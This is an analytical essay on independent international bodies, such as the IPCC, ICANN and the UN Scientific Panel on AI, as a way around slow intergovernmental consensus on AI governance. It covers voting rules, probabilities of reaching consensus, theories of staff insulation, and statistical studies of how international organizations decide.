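# Independent spin-off bodies as a way around slow intergovernmental consensus on AI

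## What an independent spin-off body is, and why consensus is slow

An independent spin-off body is a small organization that works on an international problem outside the decision procedure of the larger organization, or group of governments, that would otherwise handle it. Familiar examples are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, though each fits the label imperfectly. Since 2020, governments and international officials have set up several more for artificial intelligence, where models change within months and a treaty takes years. Supporters expect a few dozen experts to move faster than 193 governments. Critics worry that each new body divides authority further, until no body's findings are accepted as final. Judging between these views requires knowing why the larger organizations are slow.

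Most of these larger organizations are intergovernmental organizations (IGOs), standing bodies whose members are states. Examples include the United Nations (UN); the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies; and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, Tana Johnson (2016) distinguishes an IGO's staff from the government officials who use the organization and keep the staff in check through vetoes, oversight meetings and control of the money. Either group may push for a new body, which will need a mandate. A mandate is a written statement of the body's task and powers, and of who granted them.

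### How a text passes by consensus

Many IGOs adopt most of their texts by consensus, meaning that a text passes without a vote, and only if no member formally objects. According to the glossary of InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties, the chair judges the sense of the meeting and asks whether there is consensus. If every delegation stays silent, the chair declares "It is so decided".

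Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no government objects, not that every government agrees. A government can let a text pass despite disliking half of it, then put its reservations on record. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group on the security of information technology adopt its final report by consensus, then disassociated itself from four of the paragraphs. Consensus is especially entrenched in disarmament, and *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), by Ebo and Prizeman of the UN's disarmament office, collects several such episodes.

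How much a single objection can hold up a body depends on whether the body can vote instead. In the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, any member may demand a vote and the majority cannot refuse it, according to UN legal opinions compiled by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission (2007). An objector there can delay a decision and prevent a show of unity, but cannot block the decision alone. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum for negotiating arms treaties, has no such option. Its members disagree about what to negotiate first, any one of them can block the program of work, and the Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

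Governments often avoid voting even when the rules allow it. Between 1968 and 2007, UNCITRAL took only one formal vote, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. When its members could not agree on parts of a draft convention, they put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them to a later conference.

Governments seek consensus for political reasons, since a UN decision has the same legal force whether members vote on it or adopt it without objection. On some matters, the governments that would lose a vote are the ones that would have to carry out the decision. Conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may vote once they have exhausted every effort at consensus. Ebo and Prizeman write that these conferences have never adopted a decision by vote, because most governments think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

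Consensus leaves governments with texts at the "lowest common denominator", or with no text at all. Where it is the only method, any participant can "hold the others to ransom", in a phrase UNCITRAL relays. Ebo and Prizeman add that several governments may share an objection but hide behind the one delegation that voices it, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is.

The practice of deciding by consensus is already weakening on AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, generally decides by consensus, but on November 25, 2026 it put a draft resolution on AI governance to a vote. The draft passed with 79 members in favor, 57 against and 47 abstaining. The United States and the European Union had both objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

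### Where the time goes

Before an IGO can publish a joint report or declaration, governments have to agree on a mandate, choose the people who will do the work, negotiate the text and approve it, and any of these steps can stall.

Agreeing on a mandate can take a long time by itself. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and governments needed another eleven months to agree on its terms. One sentence about military AI went through at least three versions in the summer of 2025. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement. The third revision applied the phrase to the new resolution, which "does not touch" military uses. The fourth revision, in mid-July, extended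 the limit to the panel's activities, and the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept almost the same wording. The Assembly adopted that text without a vote on August 26, according to its record.

Choosing the panel's 40 members took another five and a half months. The resolution required an open call, a list from the Secretary-General (the UN's chief official), appointment by the Assembly, and no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and the ITU, the UN's culture agency UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The list came out on February 4, 2026, and the members' terms began on February 12, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes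 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly had founded the panel without a vote, but Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington notes that it voted on the names.

Negotiations can continue long after governments have adopted most of a text. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but countries cannot sign it until members complete an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines that result. In October 2026, developing countries and a group of richer ones still disagreed over the annex, allAfrica (2026) reported. Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons face a related difficulty. Their consensus rule keeps military powers in the talks, but it also lets any of them that doubts the need for new rules block an agreement.

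Approval comes last, so an objection at that stage can undo all the earlier negotiation. Russia broke consensus on the final day of the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review over wording about Ukraine, and the conference ended with no substantive outcome. Being able to vote when consensus fails greatly shortens such delays. The General Assembly had planned to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus on September 25, 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The Assembly passed it 17 days later by 153 votes to 3, though the declaration is not binding.

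Governments frustrated with slow consensus talks have sometimes negotiated elsewhere. When consensus talks failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing states to a separate conference, and the treaty negotiation that followed in Oslo in 1997 allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. States took the same route to a treaty on cluster munitions. But states can keep deciding by consensus even when their rules allow a vote. The states that joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons allowed voting in the rules for their meetings, but decided everything by consensus at all three meetings up to 2025. A body's membership seems to matter at least as much as its voting rule, which is one reason to give a question to experts who do not represent governments.

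### What counts as a spin-off body

A spin-off body is a small body that works outside the decision procedure of an intergovernmental organization (IGO) on a matter that the IGO or its members handle slowly. In the strict sense, an IGO founded the body, but in the wide sense anyone may have founded it, such as a few governments, a summit or a community of engineers. Its parent is the IGO or intergovernmental process that it came from or whose work it takes over.

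Research on spin-off bodies in the strict sense goes back mainly to Johnson. *The Making of Global Governance* (2014), the opening chapter of *Organizational Progeny*, studies new IGOs that the staff of older IGOs helped to create, which Johnson estimates make up about 65 percent of all IGOs. One of them, the International Energy Agency, decides by majority, while the OECD, whose staff helped to design it, requires unanimity. Johnson uses the term "insulation" for the weakness of states' control over such a body. Her sample contains only full IGOs, so it excludes teams of scientists with a chair and a deadline but no charter, which some of the new AI bodies more closely resemble.

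Several other kinds of body are easy to confuse with spin-off bodies. An IGO's own subsidiary committee, such as the education committee of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, works within its parent's procedure, and Johnson leaves such committees out of her count. An informal club like the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has no decision procedure to bypass. Its governments speak for themselves and still need one another's agreement, though seven can reach it sooner than 193. A treaty body, such as the conference of states that have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, takes its mandate from the treaty and answers to the parties. Private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) routinely write technical specifications that companies and regulators may adopt, whether or not an IGO is stuck.

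Three well-known bodies fit the definition to different degrees. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a spin-off in the strict sense, with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) as parents. But governments sit on it and approve its summaries, so it has kept much of the procedure that a spin-off is supposed to avoid. ICANN, the corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses, has no IGO parent. It is a spin-off only in the wide sense, because it does work that some governments would have preferred to give to the ITU. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was also a spin-off in the wide sense. Governments founded it directly, but it relied on the OECD, an IGO, for its secretariat.

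### Three meanings of speed

People who call such bodies fast may mean that any of three periods is short. Set-up time runs from the decision to create a body until its members can start work. Time to first output runs from then until the body publishes something. Time to uptake runs from publication until somebody with the power to act on the output uses it, for instance when a regulator writes a finding into a rule. Praise and press coverage do not count as uptake.

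How quickly the UN's AI panel delivered depends on the starting date. Its set-up took 508 days, from the Assembly's decision on September 22, 2024 to the start of the members' terms. The panel released its first output, a preliminary report, on July 1, 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), 139 days after the terms began. The report therefore took under five months counting from the start of the terms, but 21 months counting from the Assembly's decision, and set-up took up nearly four fifths of the longer period.

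Once in office they could move quickly, partly because the UN General Assembly's resolution does not require governments to approve the report. Formal follow-up is slower, because the resolution leaves it to intergovernmental consultations around a second meeting in New York in 2027 and to a review in the Assembly session that opens that September. Individual governments can act on the report sooner.

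### Authority, legitimacy and dilution

Uptake also depends on authority and legitimacy. Authority is the power to have one's decisions or findings treated as settling a matter, by law or by habit. A body has legitimacy when those it affects believe, because of its procedure or its results, that it has the right to do what it does. A court has authority even over people who think it unfair, and a respected group of scientists may have legitimacy without authority. Having one usually makes it easier to gain the other. Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies must balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that those that don't "lose authority and wither".

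The United States attacked the UN panel over both authority and legitimacy. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the American delegate said, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, adding that the government meant bodies open to influence from authoritarian regimes. The delegate also complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. A better selection procedure might answer that complaint, but the refusal to cede authority would probably remain whatever the procedure.

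A fast report may not speed up regulation if the group behind it lacks authority. Suppose, as an invented example, that regulators in ten countries want to know whether a particular safety test for AI models can be trusted. Five scientists form a group within a month and publish an answer three months later. An IGO committee takes twelve months to form and twelve more to report, so the group finishes 20 months earlier. But no law mentions the group, hardly anyone knows its members, and the companies whose models fail the test dispute its work. All ten regulators therefore wait for the committee and change their rules in month 26, as they would have done without the group. The group could still have sped up the change indirectly. If the committee had used the group's analysis and finished four months early, the rules would have changed four months early too.

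Now suppose that three more groups publish, each with a different answer. Companies cite whichever suits them, and regulators who would have followed the committee begin to doubt it. This is dilution, a loss of authority across a field because several bodies claim responsibility for the same matter and none settles it. Dilution requires overlap, which is easy to find in AI. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) already listed the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the ITU as bodies working toward a shared view of AI's opportunities and risks. Overlap alone doesn't prove harm, since governments may in practice treat one of the four as the main authority, and dilution begins only when they treat none of them that way.

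### The bodies under comparison

Most of the case evidence comes from eight bodies. The table gives the year each body was formally founded or commissioned, which may be well before it first met. For the UN panel, that is 2025, when a resolution set its terms, eleven months after the Assembly first decided to create it. Line-by-line approval, in the last column, means that governments agree on each sentence of a scientific summary before publication.

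| Body | Founded | Parent | Mandate | Who approves the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | 1986 | WMO, UNEP and a council of scientific unions | Advise on climate science | Its own experts |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | WMO and UNEP | Assess climate science for governments | Governments, line by line for the summaries |
| ICANN | 1998 | No IGO; it took over tasks from US government contractors | Coordinate internet names and addresses | Its own board |
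| Biodiversity platform (IPBES) | 2012 | Intergovernmental talks under UNEP | Assess science on biodiversity | Governments, line by line for the summaries |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 2020 | None at first; the OECD hosted the secretariat | Turn AI principles into practical projects | Its expert working groups |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Summarize the science on risks from general-purpose AI | Its chair and writers, after comments from government nominees |
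| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | The AI summit in Seoul | Align national testing and research | The member institutes |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Assess AI research every year, without prescribing policy | The panel itself |

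## Theory: why a small outside body should act faster, and why it may lose authority

The case for a small outside body rests on four premises. Its founders can create it without everyone's consent. Few people inside it can block its work. Governments cannot easily steer it once it is running. Somebody can use its output without sending it back through the procedure the founders wanted to avoid. If only the last premise fails, the body may publish sooner without bringing about change sooner.

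### Founding a body without everyone's consent

The International Energy Agency (IEA) was created partly to get around the OECD's unanimity rule. In late 1973 Arab oil exporters cut off the Netherlands and the United States. The OECD administered a stockpile of oil, but tapping it required every member's approval, and France and the United Kingdom withheld theirs. Other members considered changing the rule, but that would also have required unanimity, so between March and November 1974, 17 of the OECD's 24 members designed a separate agency. This account comes from Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen's *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), the draft of an article they published two years later.

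The detour worked because the opponents could not stop the others from leaving. The UN's AI panel could not take this route because it needed the General Assembly's consent. A summit host or a group of willing governments can set up a body without that consent, but governments that had no say in its mandate later have less reason to accept its results.

### The veto arithmetic

Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows, even if each member rarely objects. Suppose each member of an IGO independently lets a given text pass with probability 0.98. The chance that none of n members objects is 0.98 to the power n, which is 82 percent for 10 members, 41 percent for 44 and 2 percent for the UN's 193. If members wrote a new draft after each failure, they would need an average of 1.2 attempts with 10 members, 2.4 with 44 and 49 with 193.

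Real governments do much better than that. The Assembly, for example, adopted the AI panel's terms without a vote. The unrealistic assumption is that governments object independently of one another. Objections tend to fall on the same few texts, because some subjects are routine and others touch on war, money or sovereignty. Governments also act in blocs, and a reluctant government may let another one object instead.

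Clustering of this kind makes consensus easier overall. Say that four texts in five are routine, and that each member lets a routine text pass with probability 0.999. The remaining text is contested, and each member lets it pass with probability 0.904. The average is still 0.98, but the chances of consensus look quite different:

| Members | Every text alike (0.98) | Routine texts (0.999) | Contested texts (0.904) | Routine and contested combined |
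|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% | 36% | 86% |
| 44 | 41% | 96% | 1% | 77% |
| 193 | 2% | 82% | almost 0% | 66% |

Group size matters fairly little for routine texts. A small group has most of its advantage on contested texts, where 10 members still agree about a third of the time and 44 almost never do. Rivalry has the opposite effect to clustering. If whatever satisfies one government offends another, their objections fall on different texts, and 44 members who each block one text in 50 could between them block 44 of the 50.

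Negotiators also anticipate objections and soften or drop sentences in response, so a likely veto often leads to extra months and vaguer wording instead of outright failure. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. That round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference.

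### When the result has to go back to governments

Suppose ten experts write a report, and each has a veto and a 98 percent chance of accepting the text. They have an 82 percent chance of finishing. If all 193 governments must then endorse the report by consensus, the chance of endorsement is again 2 percent. The chance of completing both steps is 1.7 percent, so adding the expert stage gains nothing.

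The experts could still help by making governments less suspicious. If their backing halved each government's chance of objecting, from one in fifty to one in a hundred, the chance of endorsement would rise sevenfold, but only to 14 percent.

Most of the gain remains if governments can decide separately whether to use the report. With the same probability of 0.98, about 189 of the 193 would use it. Even with a probability of 0.5, about 96 would, and none would have to wait for the rest.

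Results that need a few particular states fall in between. If five states are essential and each agrees with probability 0.98, all five agree 90 percent of the time. If each is as likely to refuse as to agree, the figure drops to 3 percent. The lower figure may be closer for military AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on autonomous weapons as their capacity to deploy them rises.

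### Which tasks suit a small outside body

Information loses the least value when only some governments use it. A finding that a safeguard fails is just as useful to a regulator when no other regulator acts on it, and a company can act on it with no government involved. Action by companies matters a good deal for AI because, as Chesterman writes, private firms make many of the decisions about what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Test results are useful in much the same way, but testers need access to the models, which companies can refuse.

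A common technical format, such as one for reporting accidents, becomes more useful to each adopter as others join, so holdouts have a growing reason to adopt it. This only works if adopters settle on one format, and two rival formats from two fast bodies could be worse than a single format from a slow body.

Restraint is harder to sustain without every major developer. If several states agree not to build a dangerous kind of AI system and one major developer carries on, the others give up the system's benefits and still face the danger, so they soon have reason to start again. Some restraints do work without full participation. For example, a country that gives up landmines spares its own farmers whether or not its rivals sign. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) similarly argues that overlapping bodies suit the rules for commercial AI but not high-stakes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI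 that could match people across most kinds of work.

Restraint looks less hopeless for AI because chips, cloud computing and the most advanced models belong to a few firms in a few jurisdictions, so an agreement might need only a handful of signatures. But governments would have to negotiate it, and a panel of scientists cannot do that for them. A small body could at most tell them whether each side was keeping to the terms.

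Climate governance has produced a division of this kind. Busby (2015) points out in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of Johnson's book, that governments control the IPCC's summaries line by line but not its longer reports. The secretariat of the UN climate convention serves the meetings where governments decide what to do, and there governments control it very tightly. It had the least freedom to act of the nine environmental bureaucracies that Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner compared.

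### Why governments loosen their control

Political scientists usually describe governments as principals and international staff as their agents. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may have private aims. The standard lesson is that the further apart their aims are, the less freedom the principal should give the agent.

Johnson's theory of insulation starts from the motives of staff at existing IGOs. In *The Making of Global Governance*, states control an IGO through vetoes, oversight meetings, money and a rule that only governments' own officials may serve as delegates. Staff have reason to weaken all four in a new body within the same family, because they want secure jobs, legitimacy and progress on policies they believe in, and government interference threatens each of these.

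Staff succeed mainly by acting early. They convene a conference that forces a subject onto governments' agendas, or they circulate a complete design, so that governments debate the staff's plan instead of writing their own. Allies in other organizations or in campaign groups add pressure. Staff with a moderate amount of freedom are best placed to do this, because tightly controlled staff have no room to try and highly insulated staff have little need to. Once governments accept insulation for one task, they also find it hard to take away for the next, so the body can start work they never asked for.

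Johnson expects the argument to fail on questions of state security, and where the founding governments are capable and united. Her example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A small group of rich democracies designed it in the late 1980s around practices that the US Treasury had already developed. International staff had almost no role, and the governments kept strict control. Governance of the most advanced AI looks more like this than like most of the social and economic work that IGOs do. Several governments have their own testing institutes, and Washington already restricts exports of advanced chips. Johnson's theory therefore implies that a body dealing with dangerous AI capabilities would be less insulated from government control than one dealing with AI in schools.

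The standard lesson cannot explain why governments sometimes give wide discretion to staff who openly oppose them. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014) explain this with a two-stage model. A state, or a coalition acting as one, faces a problem that no existing IGO handles well. It can accept the problem, design a new body alone, or let an existing IGO's staff design one. A body it designs alone may not work, and the risk grows with the complexity of the task.

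If the state hands over the design, it must decide how much freedom to allow. The staff know how to build a working body, but doing it properly takes effort, and the new body may take over their jobs, so they can accept the task and put little work into it. Freedom over the design gives them a reason to make the effort. When the staff are more attached to the existing arrangement than the state is, and the work takes a lot of effort, the state gives them more freedom as the two sides' aims diverge.

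UNAIDS, the joint UN program on AIDS, fits the model. In 1993 donor governments wanted one body to replace the AIDS programs of six agencies, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The agencies opposed the merger. The donors threatened to cut their funding, but the threat wasn't credible because nobody else had the agencies' knowledge or their contacts in affected countries. The donors let the six agencies design the new body. Agency staff gave each agency a permanent seat on its board, made states rotate through 22 others, and reserved five for civil society.

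Governments give less freedom to staff who want more change than they do, since those staff will work hard without it. In the early 1980s the UN Environment Programme was planning a body to deal with pollution in the Caribbean. The United States, wary of the program's ambitions, cut its contributions, and the 1983 convention that followed lacked the targets the staff had wanted. Governments also have less reason to offer freedom when they have the expertise themselves or can choose among several agencies that have it. Companies and national institutes have much of the expertise on AI, which weakens the bargaining position of UN or OECD staff.

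States can also take back the freedom they give a body. Busby disputes that they are losing control at all, since they can cut a body's funding, take the subject elsewhere or replace its leaders. In 2011 the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, reported that recipients had diverted modest sums. Under pressure from the United States, its board created a general manager's post to oversee the administration, and the executive director resigned. Bodies that handle large sums or prepare binding decisions are probably more likely to face such intervention than bodies that publish reports.

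### Does independence make a body work better?

If governments are the main reason that international bodies perform badly, then insulation helps. If staff are the main reason, it does harm.

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) sets out two versions of the case against staff, then disputes both. Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher argue that governments cannot watch officials closely, so officials pursue bigger budgets and more influence at the governments' expense. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on habit. They argue that even officials who are not greedy come to treat rules as ends in themselves and stretch their mandates.

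Lall holds that the governments are the ones who stray. Each expects to gain from the common aim when they found a body, but circumstances later change and national interests pull them away from it. Suppose ten governments set up a body to publish safety tests of AI models, and two years later it fails a model made by one country's leading company. That government has a strong reason to delay the result, though it sincerely wanted the body at the start. Lall argues that officials have less reason to sabotage the work, because donors give more to organizations that seem to perform well and many officials joined because they shared the aim.

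A charter that promises independence gives limited protection, since no court or police force stops governments from ignoring it. Lall therefore separates independence on paper from independence in practice. In data on 53 organizations, he finds that only the second is clearly associated with better performance. Independence in practice comes partly from partners, such as charities or other IGOs, that have similar aims and enough money or influence to deter interference. It also comes from technical difficulty, which makes it hard for governments to work out in advance who would lose from a proposal, and so to oppose it.

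Both sources look weak for AI. The partners with the most money are the companies whose products the body would judge. The work is technical, but the body gains from that only if its staff know more than governments do, and the companies often know more than either. A few dozen scientists on short appointments have no large bureaucracy to defend, so they have less reason to drift from their mandate, but they also have little power to resist a determined government.

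### How several bodies can dilute authority

Independence can also reduce a body's authority, because a government can more easily ignore a report it merely received than disown a summary it approved sentence by sentence. A small body therefore has to gain acceptance through the quality of its work or the reputation of its members, which becomes harder as similar bodies multiply.

One reason is forum shopping, in which a government or company picks whichever body is most likely to give it the answer it wants. It can move an issue to a new venue, abandon an old one, create another, or play several off against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of intellectual property. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to handle it, but richer states moved it to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, where they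 got stronger rules over developing countries' protests. The United States has backed most successful moves of this kind. Companies can also forum shop. Leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority.

Creating more bodies also duplicates work, because each needs a secretariat and its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce. Poorer governments and campaign groups cannot send people to every meeting, so adding bodies favors those who can. Bodies may even work against each other. After 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to limit them.

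When several bodies work in the same field, each can also blame the others. If an AI model caused serious harm after a network of institutes had tested it, the institutes could say that a scientific panel had never warned them of the danger, and the panel could say that no regulator had asked. A government under pressure at home to act can also use the confusion, by joining a body with no powers and pointing to its membership.

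Cihon and colleagues also present the opposing case. Scholars who favor "polycentric" governance, with many centers and no single head, argue that several bodies can try different approaches and copy what works. A group that leaves a stalled negotiation can shame those who remain into acting or replace the negotiation with its own, as the states behind the landmine treaty did. Separate bodies can also come together over time, as the trade rules of 1947 and many smaller agreements did in the WTO, though that took decades.

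The most appealing argument on this side is that many bodies are unlikely to fail together, but it assumes, as the veto arithmetic did, that the bodies act independently. On that assumption, if five bodies each had an even chance of failing, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But the same few governments fund most AI bodies and the same few companies supply them with information, so the withdrawal of one government or company could cripple several bodies at once.

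### One AI organization or many

Cihon and colleagues applied these considerations to AI, asking whether governments should place it under a single international organization. A central body would have more power over states and rival organizations, and would be cheaper to run and to attend. But governments would take a long time to set it up, and it might be brittle. Lobbyists could focus on one target, and a mistake in its design could last for decades. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few major powers accept and weak rules that many do. They think forum shopping and policy coordination could favor either a central body or a fragmented field, depending on the design. A badly designed central body might be worse than a fragmented field, because it would stand in the way of a better arrangement.

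They expected fragmentation to persist and advised watching whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. Researchers could do this by surveying practitioners, mapping who cites whom, and comparing texts for contradictions.

Later writers have mostly accepted that there will be many bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected an overlapping set of institutions and treated managing their differences as essential. Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, published a book in 2025 that treats the field as fragmented and changing and offers no single blueprint. In his review of the book, Chesterman's main complaint is about the word "we", which Maas uses more than 400 times in discussing what should be done. Chesterman argues that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them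 for a common end. He adds that major institutions have usually followed a catastrophe, as the United Nations followed the Second World War.

Separate bodies may not settle into a coherent system on their own, because some founders do not want them to fit together. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, study an organization that China proposed in July 2025, open to any sovereign state and built around economic development. They interpret it as "competitive regime creation", Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's term for dissatisfied states setting up new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. A body founded to compete will not necessarily give way to another that does the job better.

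### What the theory predicts

These arguments make claims that the records of actual bodies could contradict, and some of them contradict each other.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A willing group sets up a body sooner than an IGO whose members must all consent | Set-up times are similar, or the group spends the time it saved on finding money and members |
| Output that governments and companies can adopt one by one leads to action sooner than output that needs joint endorsement | The body publishes early, but users wait for an official text |
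| Bodies that inform, test or make systems compatible achieve uptake, while bodies that seek restraint fail without the major states | Restraints hold without a major state, or information goes unused |
| Line-by-line approval slows a report but makes governments likelier to use it | Reports without such approval get as much use |
| Independence in practice improves performance (Lall) | Independent staff drift from their mandate, as Vaubel and Dreher expect |
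| Governments keep tighter control over bodies that deal with security or large sums | Such bodies gain as much freedom as others |
| Overlap leads users to pick the answer that suits them, and no body settles the matter | Bodies divide the work or merge, or users settle on one of them |

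## Statistical studies of international organizations

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on older international organizations, using data on how they vote, who controls them, how much they decide and how long they last. Nearly all the data predate the AI bodies, so they show only how organizations with similar features have tended to fare. The results generally support majority voting and the independence staff have in practice.

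### How much control governments keep over offshoots

Johnson estimated that staff of existing IGOs helped create about 65 percent of all IGOs, based on a random sample of 180 from the 2008 edition of the *Yearbook of International Organizations*. According to *The Making of Global Governance*, states founded the pre-1945 IGOs on their own. Staff took part in about 40 percent of foundings between 1945 and 1949, and in roughly 55 to 80 percent in each decade since. Taking part could mean anything from supplying information to designing almost the whole organization, so 65 percent overstates how often staff led the work.

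To measure insulation, Johnson scored each IGO on the four levers in her theory: money, oversight meetings, vetoes and delegates' seats. According to a figure Busby quotes from her book, states were 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year when staff designed an IGO with little or no state input. For example, a rate of 80 percent among similar IGOs designed by states would mean 34 percent among those designed by staff. This is the extreme case, and an IGO whose parent's staff only organized a conference would presumably differ less from one that states founded alone. Johnson also reports that offshoots are less likely to give states vetoes.

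A skeptic could reply that governments give freedom only where little is at stake. A government that cares little about a subject may let staff design the new body and then send no one to its yearly meetings, so the two would go together even if the staff's design had no effect. *Looking beyond States* (Johnson 2013) offers some evidence for the first part of this objection. It found that staff were more likely to enter the design process when the subject was far from security and other "high politics", and when states needed expertise, though the result for expertise depended somewhat on the choice of statistical model.

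Johnson argues that the pattern in her data holds despite the objection. Besides controlling for subject, she used matching, which compares offshoots with otherwise similar IGOs that states founded alone. But matching accounts only for features the researcher has recorded, and it is hard to record how much governments cared about an organization when they founded it. Only about 13 percent of the sampled IGOs, or roughly two dozen, deal with high politics, which in her coding includes defense and energy. That is a small sample for predicting how much insulation governments would allow a body that tests the most dangerous AI models.

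The measures also cover only formal controls. Johnson notes that wealthy states increasingly earmark the money they give to the UN and the World Bank, which lets them regain influence without changing an organization's rules. An offshoot with few vetoes and meetings could therefore still depend heavily on three or four donors.

### Voting rules and the number of decisions

Consensus is less common as a formal rule than its reputation suggests. Of the 266 intergovernmental organizations that Blake and Payton examined for 2004, 35 percent used unanimity or consensus, 44 percent used majority voting, and 18 percent used weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more. But governments vote less often than these rules suggest. UNCITRAL, for example, held only one formal vote in four decades.

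In *Decision-making in international organizations* (2021), Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues studied whether voting rules affect how many decisions an intergovernmental organization (IGO) makes. They collected every decision by the main intergovernmental body of 30 IGOs, half global and half regional, between 1980 and 2011. Comparing totals would mostly have shown how broad each organization's work was, since the European Union adopts several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen.

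Two indexes compare each body's output with its own past output. The short-term index divides one year's output by the output of the previous three years, and the long-term index divides it by the average of all earlier years. Both use logarithms to reduce the effect of extreme years. A score of 1 means no change, and a higher score means output has grown.

They then related these scores to three features of each IGO's design, which they scored from formal rules:

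- Pooling means giving up national vetoes in favor of majority voting.
- Delegation means giving decisions or tasks to an independent staff, court or similar body.
- Access means letting outsiders such as companies, scientists and campaign groups attend, speak or vote.

Pooling was the only one of the three with a positive effect of its own. An IGO at the third quartile for pooling (0.37) scored 0.14 higher on the long-term index than one at the first quartile (0.12). For comparison, the EU's long-term score rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting, and this rise corresponded to about 120 more decisions.

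Pooling had no clear effect on the short-term index. More pooling raised output quickly only in IGOs that already voted a lot, and its immediate effect was negative in an IGO that had relied on consensus. A reform of the voting rule might therefore disappoint its sponsors for several years. The estimated long-term effect stays positive but loses statistical significance if the model leaves out either the adjustment for worldwide events in each year or the one for lasting differences between IGOs.

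More delegation was associated with slower growth in decisions. Moving from the first quartile of delegation (0.08) to the third (0.25) lowered the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. Sommerer and colleagues estimate that the whaling commission, which passed six resolutions in 1991, would have passed four after such a change. They had expected the opposite and suspect that governments spend time and money monitoring the staff they have empowered. When they split delegation into parts, the slowdown came from independent agenda-setting and independent dispute settlement. Giving independent bodies a share in final decisions had no clear effect, so they doubt that these bodies were simply taking over the governments' work.

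Access made no clear difference on average, but it helped when combined with pooling. Moving from the first to the third quartile of access lowered the long-term index by 0.17 where pooling was lowest and raised it by 0.24 where pooling was highest. The proposed explanation is that outsiders bring information and resources, but a single veto can cancel their contribution. The Organization of American States, for example, opened itself further to outsiders in 1997, but its scores improved only after it moved toward majority voting in 2002.

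Delegation did less harm where access was high. Its estimated effect on the long-term index turns positive only once access passes about 0.8, and on the short-term index only above 1. Three quarters of the observations had access scores below 0.74, so most IGOs fell short of the point where delegation would have helped. An IGO that delegates to independent staff may do better if it also gives outsiders more access.

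The number of members had no clear effect on either index in the main models. This is a weak test of whether having more members with vetoes slows decisions, because the models mostly compare each IGO with itself over time, and few IGOs change size dramatically in 30 years. The similarity of members' voting in the UN General Assembly, a rough sign of shared interests, also had no clear effect.

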